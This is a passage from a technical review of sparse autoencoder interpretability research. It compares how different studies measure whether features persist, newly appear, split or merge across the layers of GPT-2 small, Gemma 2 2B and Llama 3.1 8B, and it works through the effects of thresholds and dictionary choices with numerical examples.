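*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of features persisted between layers 1 and 2. A feature counted as persisting if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with one in the next layer, a threshold that two directions 72° apart can meet. In later layers, 60–70% of features persisted. Between layers 0 and 1, however, 86.8% of layer 0 features had no match. This step includes everything that the first attention block and MLP add to the embeddings.

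Simple features persist more than complex ones. Cho and colleagues identified features that respond to a single word and its variants. Between layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 small, the similarity of these features was 10.7 standard deviations above the average for random pairs of directions, compared with 4.0 for other features. Between layers 5 and 6, the most similar pairs were mostly features for individual names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". Feature descriptions were also much more alike in the most similar pairs, with an average text similarity of 0.68, than in the least similar pairs, with an average of 0.16. The gap was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, at 0.61 and 0.32. High similarity in direction is a reasonable sign that the meaning has continued, but a rate based on a threshold of 0.3 includes many weaker matches.

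### Replacing a layer of Gemma 2 2B

When Balagansky and colleagues applied SAE Match to adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B, their language-model judge rated almost no pairs in the early layers as the same. The share rated the same began to rise after layer 10. The probability that matched features were active together followed a similar pattern but did not fall to zero in the early layers. Some of those early matches therefore had predictive value even though their descriptions differed. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe.

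To see how long features last, the study matched layers 10, 12 and 20 with every later layer. The average rating of the matches fell gradually with distance but remained significant for about five layers. This estimate depends mainly on layers 10 and 12, because Gemma 2 2B has only five layers after layer 20. Composing the matches between adjacent layers, instead of matching distant layers directly, worked adequately over short distances, especially in later layers, but then diverged from the direct matches. One wrong match sends the rest of a chain to the wrong feature.

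Another test does not depend on descriptions. If most features continue unchanged, it should be possible to skip a layer and approximate its result by relabelling the features of the layer before. Let $h_t$ be the residual stream after layer $t$. The procedure has four steps:

1. The layer $t$ encoder turns $h_t$ into feature activations.
2. The permutation $\pi$ gives the activation of each feature $i$ to its partner $\pi(i)$ in layer $t+1$.
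3. The layer $t+1$ decoder turns these activations into an estimate $\hat h_{t+1}$.
4. The model continues from $\hat h_{t+1}$ without running layer $t+1$.

With folded weights, the procedure also corrects for the growth of the stream. Suppose a feature has an activation of 20 and a threshold of 10, and its partner has a threshold of 11. The folded activation is 20 / 10 = 2, so the partner contributes 2 × 11 = 22 along its own direction.

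Balagansky and colleagues measured how much the model's prediction loss increased, $\Delta L$, and how well the estimate matched the true vector:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat h_{t+1} - h_{t+1})}{\mathrm{Var}(h_{t+1})}.$$

Their printed formula omits the "1 −", but they treat higher values as better. They used 100 samples each of web text, Wikipedia articles and code. Replacing a layer from layer 10 onwards caused little loss, except that quality dropped on code at the last layer. Replacing earlier layers did more harm.

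A small loss might only mean that the skipped layer did little, so a more informative comparison is with a baseline in which the model continues from the layer $t$ reconstruction without relabelling. Relabelling explained about as much of the variance as the baseline in later layers, but less in early layers. A tie is close to the best possible result, since relabelling cannot add information that the skipped layer would have computed. The tie also shows that the matched features of later layers can together rebuild nearly the same vector. However, a few strongly active features may account for most of that vector, so many weaker features could be badly matched without much effect on the result.

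Balagansky and colleagues repeated the test on layers 20 and 21 with five pairs of dictionaries that had different L0 values. Relabelling increased the loss more than the baseline did, so the matching introduced some error even at this depth. Explained variance was highest at an L0 of about 70. Dictionaries with fewer active features reconstructed the vector less well, and features seem to have been harder to match correctly when more than 100 were active. They also tried relabelling only the features with the closest matches and leaving the others with their old directions. Explained variance was generally higher when the relabelled pairs had a lower squared error, as expected if the error reflects how well a feature continues.

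*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) tests more directly whether one direction persists, using the larger Gemma 2 9B. It examines a layer 28 feature that strongly affects the model's behaviour, and finds features with very similar decoder directions in adjacent layers. Adding the layer 28 direction to the residual stream at earlier layers changed the behaviour about as much as adding it at layer 28, so the intervening layers evidently left much of the added vector in place. The model itself may still write little along that direction before layer 28.

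### One dictionary for all layers

If all layers share a dictionary, there is no need to match features between layers. A feature has the same direction everywhere, and it persists on a token if it stays active from one layer to the next. Lawson and colleagues trained such a multi-layer SAE by treating the vector from each layer as a separate training example. They mostly used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but also tested GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The main dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with TopK set to 32 active features per vector. On the Pythia models, the dictionaries left 8–11% of the variance unexplained and performed comparably to single-layer SAEs. The unexplained share was higher for Gemma (21%) and Llama (30%).

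To test their expectation that features would stay on once active, Lawson and colleagues measured how each feature's activation was distributed over layers. For feature $j$ on token $t$, the share at layer $l$ is

$$P(L=l \mid t,j) = \frac{z_j(x_{t,l})}{\sum_{l'} z_j(x_{t,l'})}.$$

The variance of $L$ is zero if the feature is active at only one layer and grows as its activity spreads out. Suppose that a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 8 on another, with equal strength. Its variance is zero on each token but 6.25 when the two tokens are pooled. Lawson and colleagues compared the two kinds of variance using two ratios:

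$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J,T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}.$$

Here $J$ is a randomly chosen feature and $T$ is a token on which it is active. The left-hand ratio measures how widely one feature's activity spreads over layers when all tokens are pooled, relative to the spread for all features together. It was between 54% and 88% and broadly increased with model size. The right-hand ratio measures how much of a feature's spread remains on a single token, which was only about 1–10%. Most of a feature's spread therefore came from its being active at different layers on different tokens.

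These percentages make the typical run of layers seem shorter than it is, because variance depends on the square of distance. A feature that is equally active at $w$ consecutive layers has a variance of $(w^2-1)/12$. In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers and a left-hand ratio of 70%, a right-hand ratio of 1% would correspond roughly to a run of 1.4 layers, and 10% to a run of 3.3. Features still switch off much sooner than Lawson and colleagues expected, but the results are consistent with some runs of several layers.

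The effect of dictionary width also depends on the measure. The pooled variance ratio increased as the dictionary became wider. Lawson and colleagues also counted the layers at which a feature was active on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens. This count fell with width, though they note that it depends strongly on the threshold.

Lawson and colleagues found little sign that the runs are short because the dictionary contains several copies of the same feature, each for a different layer. Very few pairs of features had similar decoder directions, and the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was only 0.18–0.28. The runs could also be short because the same information has a different direction at each layer. To correct for this, they used the tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's vector into the form used at the final layer. Features then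 stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the pooled ratio fell to around 40% and the overall pattern was similar. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output rather than to align features, so it may miss some changes of direction.

It may seem odd that features change so often when the vectors at adjacent layers are so similar. The two findings are compatible if the active features have very unequal strengths. Suppose that 32 perpendicular features are active, four with an activation of 8 and 28 with an activation of 1. If the next layer keeps the strong ones and replaces all the weak ones, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is

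$$\frac{4 \times 8^2}{4 \times 8^2 + 28 \times 1^2} = \frac{256}{284} \approx 0.90,$$

even though 28 of the 32 active features are new. TopK makes such turnover more likely, because the information that a layer adds can push weaker features out of the top 32 without removing their contributions from the stream. Lawson and colleagues themselves blame gradual changes in the representation, and perhaps the increasing size of the changes that later layers make.

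### Why studies disagree about depth

Balcells and colleagues found that features persisted less in later layers of GPT-2 small. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, also found a decline in the one model they tested, where a linear map from an earlier layer predicted fewer features well in deeper layers. SAE Match, however, found that features persisted more in later layers of Gemma 2 2B. Laptev and colleagues found that, from about layer 16 of that model onwards, a growing share of active features had an active match only in the previous residual stream, not in the attention or MLP output.

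| Study | Model | What counts as continuing | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 | Below 50%, falling to about 20% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 13% from layer 0, 84% from layer 1, then 60–70% |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 17% from layer 0, 48% from layer 1, then over 95% |
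| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | One-to-one match with the same description | Near zero in early layers, rising after layer 10 |
| Laptev and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Active match only in the previous residual stream | Rising from about layer 16 |
| Szablewski and Masiak | One model | Accurate linear prediction from an earlier layer | Falling |

Cho and colleagues applied the same rule to GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and found that, after the step from layer 1 to layer 2, persistence fell in GPT-2 small and rose in Gemma 2 2B. The choice of measure therefore cannot fully explain the difference. It is plausible that the models themselves differ, since GPT-2 small has fewer than half as many layers and each may have to do more of the computation. Lawson and colleagues' finding that adjacent vectors are more similar in larger models also supports this. But the two models also have different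 kinds of dictionary (ReLU and JumpReLU), so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of its SAEs.

Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main dimensions of the decoder directions at adjacent layers, scoring identical subspaces 1 and perpendicular ones 0. After the first step between layers, GPT-2 small scored above 0.9. Gemma 2 2B scored 0.34–0.42 over the next four steps and averaged 0.51 after that. GPT-2 small therefore looks more stable than Gemma by this measure, but less stable when individual features are compared.

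The layer at which the rise appears in Gemma also depends on the measure. By Cho and colleagues' rule, over 95% of features have a match soon after layer 2, but SAE Match finds almost no pairs with the same description until layer 10. Poor descriptions of early features could explain some of this gap, but not all of the later rise, because co-activation and the layer-replacement test also improve with depth and do not use descriptions.

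The two remaining studies measure something different from persistence. Laptev and colleagues separate features with an active match only in the previous stream from those that also have one in the MLP output. The stream-only group could therefore grow because MLPs contribute less, even if no more features persist. Szablewski and Masiak's linear map can combine many earlier features, so it can predict a feature that has no single counterpart among them. They also used a different set of features for each target layer, which makes their comparison across depths less exact.

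A correlation threshold of 0.95 favours simple features, and in GPT-2 small 91% of the single-word features that Cho and colleagues identified are in layer 0. Part of the decline that Balcells and colleagues found may therefore come from more complex features just missing the threshold. The threshold is unlikely to explain the direction of the trend, because Cho and colleagues also found some decline after layer 1 with a much looser rule. The same threshold may also be stricter in some models than in others. When Droste and colleagues lowered their cosine threshold from 0.7 to 0.4, the share of strong causal effects that it missed fell by less than a third in Pythia-160M, but by almost two-thirds, to 18.9%, among the candidates they tested in Gemma 3 4B.

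Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches in Gemma mainly to large differences in L0 between the dictionaries. L0 is 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 for layers 0 to 5. When they chose dictionaries with more similar L0, explained variance improved significantly. But uneven L0 can explain only part of the early weakness, because L0 is already steady between layers 6 and 10, at 69–77, and the judge still rated almost no pairs there as the same.

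It may also lower the rates in GPT-2 small, where L0 grows by an average of 22% per layer up to layer 9. If a feature's counterpart is active on all the same tokens and on 22% more, and every activation is 0 or 1, their correlation is about $1/\sqrt{1.22} \approx 0.91$, which is too low to count as a match at a threshold of 0.95. The effect on real activations is probably smaller, because the additional ones may be weak. A steady rise in L0 would also lower the rate at every layer rather than make it fall with depth. But the GPT-2 dictionaries leave more variance unexplained in later layers, so more of the model's variables may lack a feature there.

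The most likely explanation is a difference between GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, or between their dictionaries. The measure and threshold probably also affect the size of the trend and the layer where it starts. Repeating the Pearson test on Gemma 2 2B, with several thresholds and dictionaries of equal L0, would show whether the rise with depth still appears under a stricter measure. Separating the effect of the model from that of its dictionaries would also require training the same kind of SAE on both models.

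## Where new features first appear

For a similarity measure $s$ and a threshold $\tau$, the share of features in layer $l+1$ that are new, with no counterpart in layer $l$, is

$$N_{l+1}(s,\tau) = \frac{\text{number of features } j \text{ in layer } l+1 \text{ with } \max_i s(i,j) < \tau}{\text{number of features in layer } l+1}.$$

The search now starts from the later layer, so this share need not equal one minus the persistence rate. Suppose that layers $l$ and $l+1$ each have two features, and that the features of layer $l$ have similarities of 0.90 and 0.88 to the same feature in layer $l+1$ and at most 0.85 to the other. At a threshold of 0.87, both features of layer $l$ persist, but half of the features of layer $l+1$ are new.

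A feature can be new for several reasons. Take one in layer 8 that is active on "evidence" in court reports and has no counterpart in layer 7:

- *Computation.* The layer 8 MLP has combined the word "evidence" with signs of a legal passage, both already stored at this token, into something more specific.
- *Transfer.* The attention block has copied information from another token, such as "trial" earlier in the sentence. The information is new at this position but not new to the model.
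- *A new dictionary entry.* The stream already carried the information at layer 7, but only the layer 8 dictionary has a feature for it.

Thresholds can make these cases hard to tell apart. Suppose a JumpReLU feature needs an input above 10 to be active. The stream entering the layer supplies 8, and the MLP adds 4. The feature goes from inactive to an activation of 12, although two-thirds of its input was already in the stream.

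Droste and colleagues measured the MLP's contribution with a single dictionary. They encoded the stream after the layer twice with the same SAE, once as it was and once with the MLP output subtracted, and took the difference in each feature's activation. This rules out a change of dictionary as the cause of the difference, but it can still exaggerate the MLP's contribution. In the example above, subtracting the MLP output leaves an input of 8, which is too low to activate the feature, so the difference would be the full 12.

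The number of single-token features at each layer can depend heavily on the dictionary, even though the current token's identity is in the stream from the beginning. Cho and colleagues counted these features in two sets of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, they took the 1% of features whose decoder directions most clearly favored one token's embedding over all others, then kept those with a cosine similarity above 0.2 to that embedding. Gemma Scope had 82 such features at layer 0, 156 at layer 1 and 131 at layer 6. The other set had 260, 64 and 322. It was twice as wide and used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. Between layers 0 and 1, single-token features therefore seem to appear in Gemma Scope and vanish in the other set, although the model is the same.

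### Tracing a feature to its source

The matches that Laptev and colleagues find for each feature in the previous residual stream ($R$), the attention output ($A$) and the MLP output ($M$) also suggest where the feature came from. If the feature has decoder direction $d'$ and all directions have length one, its score for source $P$ is

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d' \cdot d^{(P)}_k,$$

where $d^{(P)}_k$ are the directions in that source's dictionary. The pattern of high and low scores gives the feature a label. The eight groups from their main experiment, which depend on which matches are active rather than on the scores, correspond roughly to these labels:

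| Label | High similarity to | Groups, by which matches are active |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over ("translated") | Previous stream only | Stream |
| Processed | Previous stream and at least one block | Stream and MLP; stream and attention; all three |
| Newly made ("newborn") | One or both blocks only | MLP; attention; MLP and attention |
| Unexplained | None | None ("from nowhere") |

The scheme requires all the dictionaries to describe vectors in the same space. Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries do not meet this condition, because they were trained on activations from an intermediate point in the attention block, where vectors have 2,048 dimensions instead of 2,304. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own attention dictionaries for every layer.

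Laptev and colleagues set the boundary between high and low similarity separately for each layer, and where they set it can change a feature's label. Feature 16335 in layer 7, part of a chain of features about particle physics, has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and measurements and 0.30 to a feature about dark matter in the previous stream. Feature 8130 in layer 17 has a similarity of 0.79 to an MLP feature about gauge theories and 0.48 to its match in the previous stream. They classify both features as processed. In a later experiment, however, they ended a chain wherever the similarity to the previous stream fell below 0.5, and by that standard both features would be newly made.

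### New features by depth in Gemma 2 2B

The experiment covered 5,000 tokens, 1,250 from each of the four text sources. A feature counts once for each token on which it is active, so a feature active on 50 tokens counts 50 times. The resulting shares describe the features in use at each layer and do not show what fraction of the dictionary's 16,000 features is new.

Laptev and colleagues divide the model into three depth ranges. In layers 0–5, the origins of features are mostly unclear, and the share of features in each group settles only by about layer 5. These shares stay fairly stable in layers 6–15. In layers 16–25, a growing share of features has an active match only in the previous stream, while the share with an active match only in the MLP output rises briefly at layer 18 and then declines. Laptev and colleagues conclude that later layers form fewer new features than the middle ones.

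The general decline is plausible, since SAE Match also found that features persisted more in the later layers of this model. The bump at layer 18 is weaker evidence, because one unusual dictionary could produce it. For example, if the layer 17 dictionary lacked features found in its neighbours, more of the features at layer 18 would seem to come from the MLP alone. Repeating the analysis with Gemma Scope dictionaries of a different width or L0 would test whether an unusual dictionary caused the bump.

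Results for the four text sources differed mainly in the later layers. Laptev and colleagues point out that the Python code contains the least natural language and that the children's stories use the simplest language. The layer at which new features become rare may therefore depend partly on the input text.

A feature can also change groups from one token to the next. A feature with an active match only in the attention output on one token had a 0.45 probability of also appearing in the group with active matches in both the attention output and the previous stream. The same feature can therefore look newly made in one context and processed in another. Laptev and colleagues suggest estimating the most probable groups for each feature. Lawson and colleagues saw a similar dependence on context with their shared dictionary.

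Laptev and colleagues suggest that sporadic activations or matching errors may explain why "from nowhere", the group with no active match, is the largest. Most of these features probably have a similar direction in the previous layer's dictionary, but the feature with that direction was inactive on the token in question. By the loose rule of Cho and colleagues, under 5% of features in Gemma's later layers lack a match in the next layer, whereas the largest of eight groups must contain at least an eighth of all the activations. Cho and colleagues searched forwards, so the share of features with no match in the previous layer could be different.

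A smaller test supports this. Laptev and colleagues took 13,106 active features from layers 6, 12 and 18 and accepted any of the five closest directions as a match, instead of only the closest. Many more features had an active match, and many more had one in both the previous stream and the MLP output. Some of the extra matches must be coincidences, because five candidates are more likely than one to include an active feature. Even so, checking only the closest direction probably misses the source of some features that look new or unexplained.

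### Llama Scope and the scarcity of attention origins

Llama-3.1-8B, studied with Llama Scope, gave partly similar results. The share of features with an active match only in the previous stream again rose in later layers, and Laptev and colleagues again saw three depth ranges, in layers 0–8, 9–16 and 17–31. They relate the ranges to earlier work on individual neurons, which found different degrees of specialisation in the first 20%, the next 40% and the last 40% of layers. Gemma's ranges fit that division well, covering 23%, 38% and 38% of its layers, but Llama's fit it less well, covering 28%, 25% and 47%.

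The main difference was that features with an active attention match were rare in Gemma but common in Llama, where the eight groups were also more even in size. In their main text, Laptev and colleagues cite the similar pattern across Llama's layers as a sign that the rarity is a real property of both models. In their appendix, however, they stress the contrast in overall shares and conclude that their own Gemma attention dictionaries were perhaps not trained well enough. The appendix is more convincing, because a property of both models should not produce such different shares.

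Attention dictionaries are also harder to train than others. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of activations in several model families, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Effective rank equals the number of dimensions if the activations vary equally in every direction, and is lower if a few directions dominate. It was about 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs, and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. An SAE's features usually start as random directions, many of which poorly fit the part of the space that attention outputs occupy. These features often end up dead, meaning they are never active.

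In the Llama Scope dictionaries, Wang and colleagues found more dead features where the effective rank was lower. They then trained attention dictionaries with a million features for Llama-3.1-8B, and cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% by initialising the features within the part of the space that the activations occupy and using a different optimiser.

Dead features could cause attention origins to be missed, because a match that is dead never activates and a dictionary with fewer working features is less likely to contain a good match. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Llama Scope's attention dictionaries also have many dead features and attention origins were still common there. Attention may also create fewer kinds of new feature than the MLP, since its outputs vary along fewer directions. Better attention dictionaries for Gemma would help distinguish these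 explanations.

The MLP results could have a similar problem at the end of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP outputs of the last two layers also had a low effective rank and many dead features. If the same is true of Gemma 2 2B, it might exaggerate the fall in MLP origins in layers 24 and 25, but it would not explain why the fall begins after layer 18.

### Features with several parents

A feature can also have a low similarity to every feature in the previous layer because it combines several of them. Suppose that its direction is the sum of $n$ perpendicular directions of equal length. Its cosine similarity to each of them is

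$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.71 for two parents, 0.50 for four and 0.33 for nine. A feature that stands for a combination of nine earlier features could therefore look new even if the layer had written nothing along its direction.

Most of the strong causal effects that Droste and colleagues found in Pythia-160M involved a target feature with close to zero similarity to the earlier residual stream feature and only moderate similarity to the MLP feature. Laptev and colleagues' scheme might label such a target newly made or unexplained, depending on the thresholds.

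Even when the MLP writes a new direction, the new feature usually depends on features already in the residual stream. Droste and colleagues took the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of a residual stream feature and an MLP feature, and removed the residual stream feature. In 91.9% of the pairs, the MLP feature's activation fell by at least two standard deviations. The figure for all MLP features is probably lower, because these were the highest-ranked pairs. Calling a feature "newly made" therefore means only that its direction is new, since the feature may still depend heavily on earlier ones.

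In Gemma 3 4B, similarity to the MLP feature was more informative. When Droste and colleagues ranked candidates by this similarity alone, the top 30,000 included 68.2% of the confirmed strong effects. Ranking by similarity to the residual stream feature recovered only 13.8%. This supports treating high MLP similarity as a sign of an MLP origin, at least in Gemma models. However, the experiment measured the effect of removing the MLP feature, so it does not compare the two sources fairly. Laptev and colleagues also removed residual stream features and found that these were the most influential parents.

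### Dating concepts without a dictionary

Another way to date the onset of a concept is to collect texts that differ in that concept and ask at which layer the model's activations tell them apart. This needs no SAE, so a missing dictionary entry cannot delay the result. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, used 250 pairs of texts for each of seven concepts, such as negation, sentiment and credibility, and compared the residual stream vectors at the last token. The separation at layer $l$ is

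$$S(l) = \frac{\|\bar h_A - \bar h_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}},$$

where $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the average vectors of the two sets of texts, and $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are their covariance matrices. The numerator is the distance between the averages, and the denominator is the typical spread within each set. If all the vectors double in length, both double, so the growth of the stream with depth does not increase $S(l)$.

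Henry located the peaks of this curve and divided the model's depth at the low points between them into "concept allocation zones". Across 35 models, concepts had an average of 2.20 zones each, so many have no single layer at which they form. The zones cover the whole model and the first always begins at layer 0, so the peaks are the useful markers. They show where a concept is most distinct, which may be well after it first becomes detectable.

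In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, negation peaked at 27% of the model's depth. Temporal order, certainty, moral valence, sentiment and causation peaked between 44% and 52%, and credibility peaked at 94%. These positions are not very stable. Before Henry rebuilt the dataset, credibility peaked at 60%. In a check on four models, replacing the text pairs with pairs from a wider range of sources moved a concept's peak by a median of 9.4 percentage points, or about two and a half layers in a model as deep as Gemma 2 2B. The concepts also did not peak in a consistent order across models. The median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05, although it rose to 0.43 under a different rule for choosing each concept's main peak. The results confirmed none of the seven predictions Henry had made in advance.

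The same data show how an existing concept could look new to a dictionary. In 34 cases with both a shallow and a deep peak, Henry compared the directions that separated the texts at the two peaks. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. In some models, the similarity fell as low as 0.35 between adjacent layers. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), follows the direction layer by layer within each zone, where it continues to rotate. A cosine threshold of 0.5 could therefore count a feature as new when the concept had only changed direction. But Henry leaves open whether the two peaks reflect one rotating direction or two separate features that both distinguish the texts, in which case the deeper feature would be new.

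In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B, the same model that Laptev and colleagues studied. At every layer they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each use one direction in the residual stream. They took a concept to emerge at the layer where its probe score rose most from the previous layer. By this measure, truthfulness emerged at layer 14 and toxicity at layer 22, and sentiment also emerged late. The score for reasoning was below its starting level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15.

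These dates agree with the SAE results only broadly, in that both suggest the model keeps forming new information well beyond the early layers. But none of the dates that Palit and colleagues report falls at layer 18, and toxicity rises most steeply at a depth where MLP-made features are already becoming rarer. The two findings are compatible because a few concepts can form late even while most active features carry over from earlier layers. The late dates may also be partly an effect of the measure. The probe score is the dot product of the probe's direction with the residual stream vector, so it can increase just because the vectors get longer. Dates from one model also may not apply to another. In Llama 3.2 1B, the score for truthfulness rose most at layer 1.

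Henry did not compare the zones with SAE features, and the separation curves of Gemma 2 models have only faint secondary peaks. A direct test would apply both methods to the same labelled texts in Gemma 2 2B. If the texts became separable several layers before any single SAE feature distinguished them, the feature's first appearance would probably be due to the dictionary. If both happened at the same layer, computation or transfer from another token would be a more likely cause.

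## Splitting and merging between layers

A feature may lack a close counterpart in the next layer because several narrower features have replaced it. A method that compares features one pair at a time then counts the feature as having disappeared, even though the next layer's dictionary still covers everything it detected. Balcells and colleagues suspect that some of the features they count as disappearing in GPT-2 small have split or merged, but their counts do not separate these cases from real losses.

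### Definitions by co-activation and by direction

Call the upstream feature the parent and the downstream features its children. By co-activation, a split has three conditions. Each child is active almost only on tokens where the parent is active, so its necessity is close to 1. The children are rarely active on the same token. Together they cover nearly all of the parent's tokens, so their sufficiencies add up to about 1. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) expresses the same idea for a smaller and a larger SAE, treating each feature as a set of inputs:

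$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l.$$

In a merge, several parents have one child. Each parent's sufficiency is then close to 1, and the necessities add up to about 1.

By direction, a split means that each child writes along the parent's direction $d$ and adds something of its own:

$$d'_j = \frac{d + a\,u_j}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}.$$

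Here $u_j$ is a direction specific to child $j$, and $a$ is its size relative to the shared part. If the specific directions are perpendicular to $d$ and to each other, the cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{1+a^2}$ between child and parent and $1/(1+a^2)$ between two children. These are 0.89 and 0.80 when $a = 0.5$, and 0.71 and 0.50 when $a = 1$. A child with a large $a$ can therefore fall below a cosine threshold.

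In a merge, one direction replaces two. If the parents' directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the best single direction lies halfway between them and misses a share $(1-c)/2$ of each parent's squared length, which is 10% for $c = 0.8$ and 50% for $c = 0$. A dictionary can therefore merge two similar features with little added reconstruction error, even if the model has changed nothing. When the parents' directions are nearly perpendicular and the parents are active on different tokens, a merge without much reconstruction error suggests that the layer wrote something common to both.

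### A worked example

Suppose every activation is 0 or 1, and a parent feature is active on 1,000 of 10 million tokens. Two child features in the next layer divide those tokens, with one active on 600 and the other on the remaining 400.

| Measure | Child with 600 tokens | Child with 400 tokens | Both children taken together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
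| Jaccard similarity | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1 |

For sparse features, the correlation between a parent and a child that is active on a subset of its tokens is about $\sqrt{n_j/n_i}$, which gives $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ and $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. Both values are below the threshold of 0.95 that Balcells and colleagues used, so their method would count this split as one disappearance and two first appearances, and the corresponding merge as two disappearances and one first appearance.

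To pass a threshold of 0.95, a child needs $0.95^2$, or about 90%, of the parent's tokens. If one child passes, the split would look like a persistent feature plus an unrelated new feature. Two children that are never active together can both match the parent only if the threshold is at most $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.

Suvorikova and colleagues generalized the square-root rule to activations of any size. Their co-activation measure is the square root of the child's share of the parent's total squared activation. If the parent's activation is 1 on the 600 tokens and 2 on the 400, the child with 400 tokens accounts for 1,600 of the 2,200 total. Its similarity to the parent is 0.85, against 0.52 for the other child, so the child that covers fewer tokens matches the parent better.

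Dictionary size limits how often features can split. Bloom's GPT-2 small dictionaries all have the same width, and a feature that splits in two takes up one entry in its own layer but two in the next. If many features split from one layer to the next, others must merge or disappear, or some entries in the earlier dictionary must never have been active.

### What each matching rule can detect

SAE Match allows each feature only one partner, so when a feature splits, it would match the parent with one child and the other child with whichever upstream feature remains. Balagansky and colleagues sorted their matches between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B by squared error and found that the two features in the pairs with the largest errors had nothing in common. The second child of a split could be in such a pair.

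Nearest-neighbour matching detects either splits or merges, depending on the direction of the search:

| Rule | How a split appears | How a merge appears |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one assignment | One match and one unrelated pair | One match and one unrelated pair |
| One parent for each downstream feature | Two children with the same parent | One match, and a parent without a child |
| One successor for each upstream feature | One match, and a child without a parent | Two parents with the same child |
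| All pairs above a threshold | Two links, if the threshold is low enough | Two links, if the threshold is low enough |
| Optimal transport | The parent's weight divides between two children | Two parents' weights go to the same child |

Laptev and colleagues take only the closest match from each source, so their method cannot link a feature to two parents in the previous residual stream. They mention taking the $k$ closest features instead, which would allow both splitting and merging, but focus on $k = 1$. Cao and colleagues' method has the same limitation because it picks a single nearest source for each target feature.

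A shared nearest parent is weak evidence of a split by itself. If each downstream feature were assigned a parent at random from an upstream dictionary of the same size, about 26% of parents would still have two or more children. Counting a split should therefore also require high similarity, or a check that the children jointly cover the tokens on which the parent is active.

Optimal transport can divide a parent feature's weight unequally between its children. In the example, Suvorikova and colleagues' method would send 60% to one child and 40% to the other. These percentages are exact only if the three features are considered in isolation, because in a full dictionary the split also depends on how weight is assigned to the other features.

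A sparse probe can test directly whether a group of features covers a parent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognise a token's first letter from only $k$ features of one dictionary. They counted a split when adding one more feature raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. In a dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, the score for the letter L rose sharply from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$, because one feature was active on tokens starting with "l" and another on tokens starting with "L".

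The same test could work between layers, with the parent's activity as the label to predict. In the worked example, the larger child would score 0.75 alone, and the two children together would score 1.

### Narrowing features in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues found several cases in which a general feature leads to a narrower one. In one case, a general "evidence" feature in layer 2 is related to a layer 4 feature that specialises in court evidence. In another, feature 16673 in layer 5 is active on "special" in several contexts, while feature 5871 in layer 7 is active mainly on "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. They found both cases by grouping features with high necessity scores.

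A single narrow child does not establish a complete split, since other features would have to cover scientific evidence or special offers. Some groups did contain features that seemed to specialise in mutually exclusive contexts. In the illustrated groups, features from the same layer also had decoder cosine similarities of at least 0.75, although the grouping did not use directions. We would expect such similarity between siblings that share a parent's direction. In the simple geometric model above, siblings with a similarity of 0.75 would each have a similarity of 0.87 to their parent.

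In the "special" case, it is hard to tell whether the split comes from the model's computation or from the dictionary. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Special" cannot depend on "Agent". The narrow feature must depend on earlier words, such as the name of a police agency, and attention has to copy that information to this position. If attention did so after layer 5, the split reflects computation. But the information may have arrived earlier and had its own feature in layer 5, such as one for law enforcement, in which case the layer 7 dictionary may only have given the combination a single entry. Balcells and colleagues say they have no theory of how features specialise, and suggest comparing the decoder weights of the general and the specific feature.

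### AND-like and OR-like combinations

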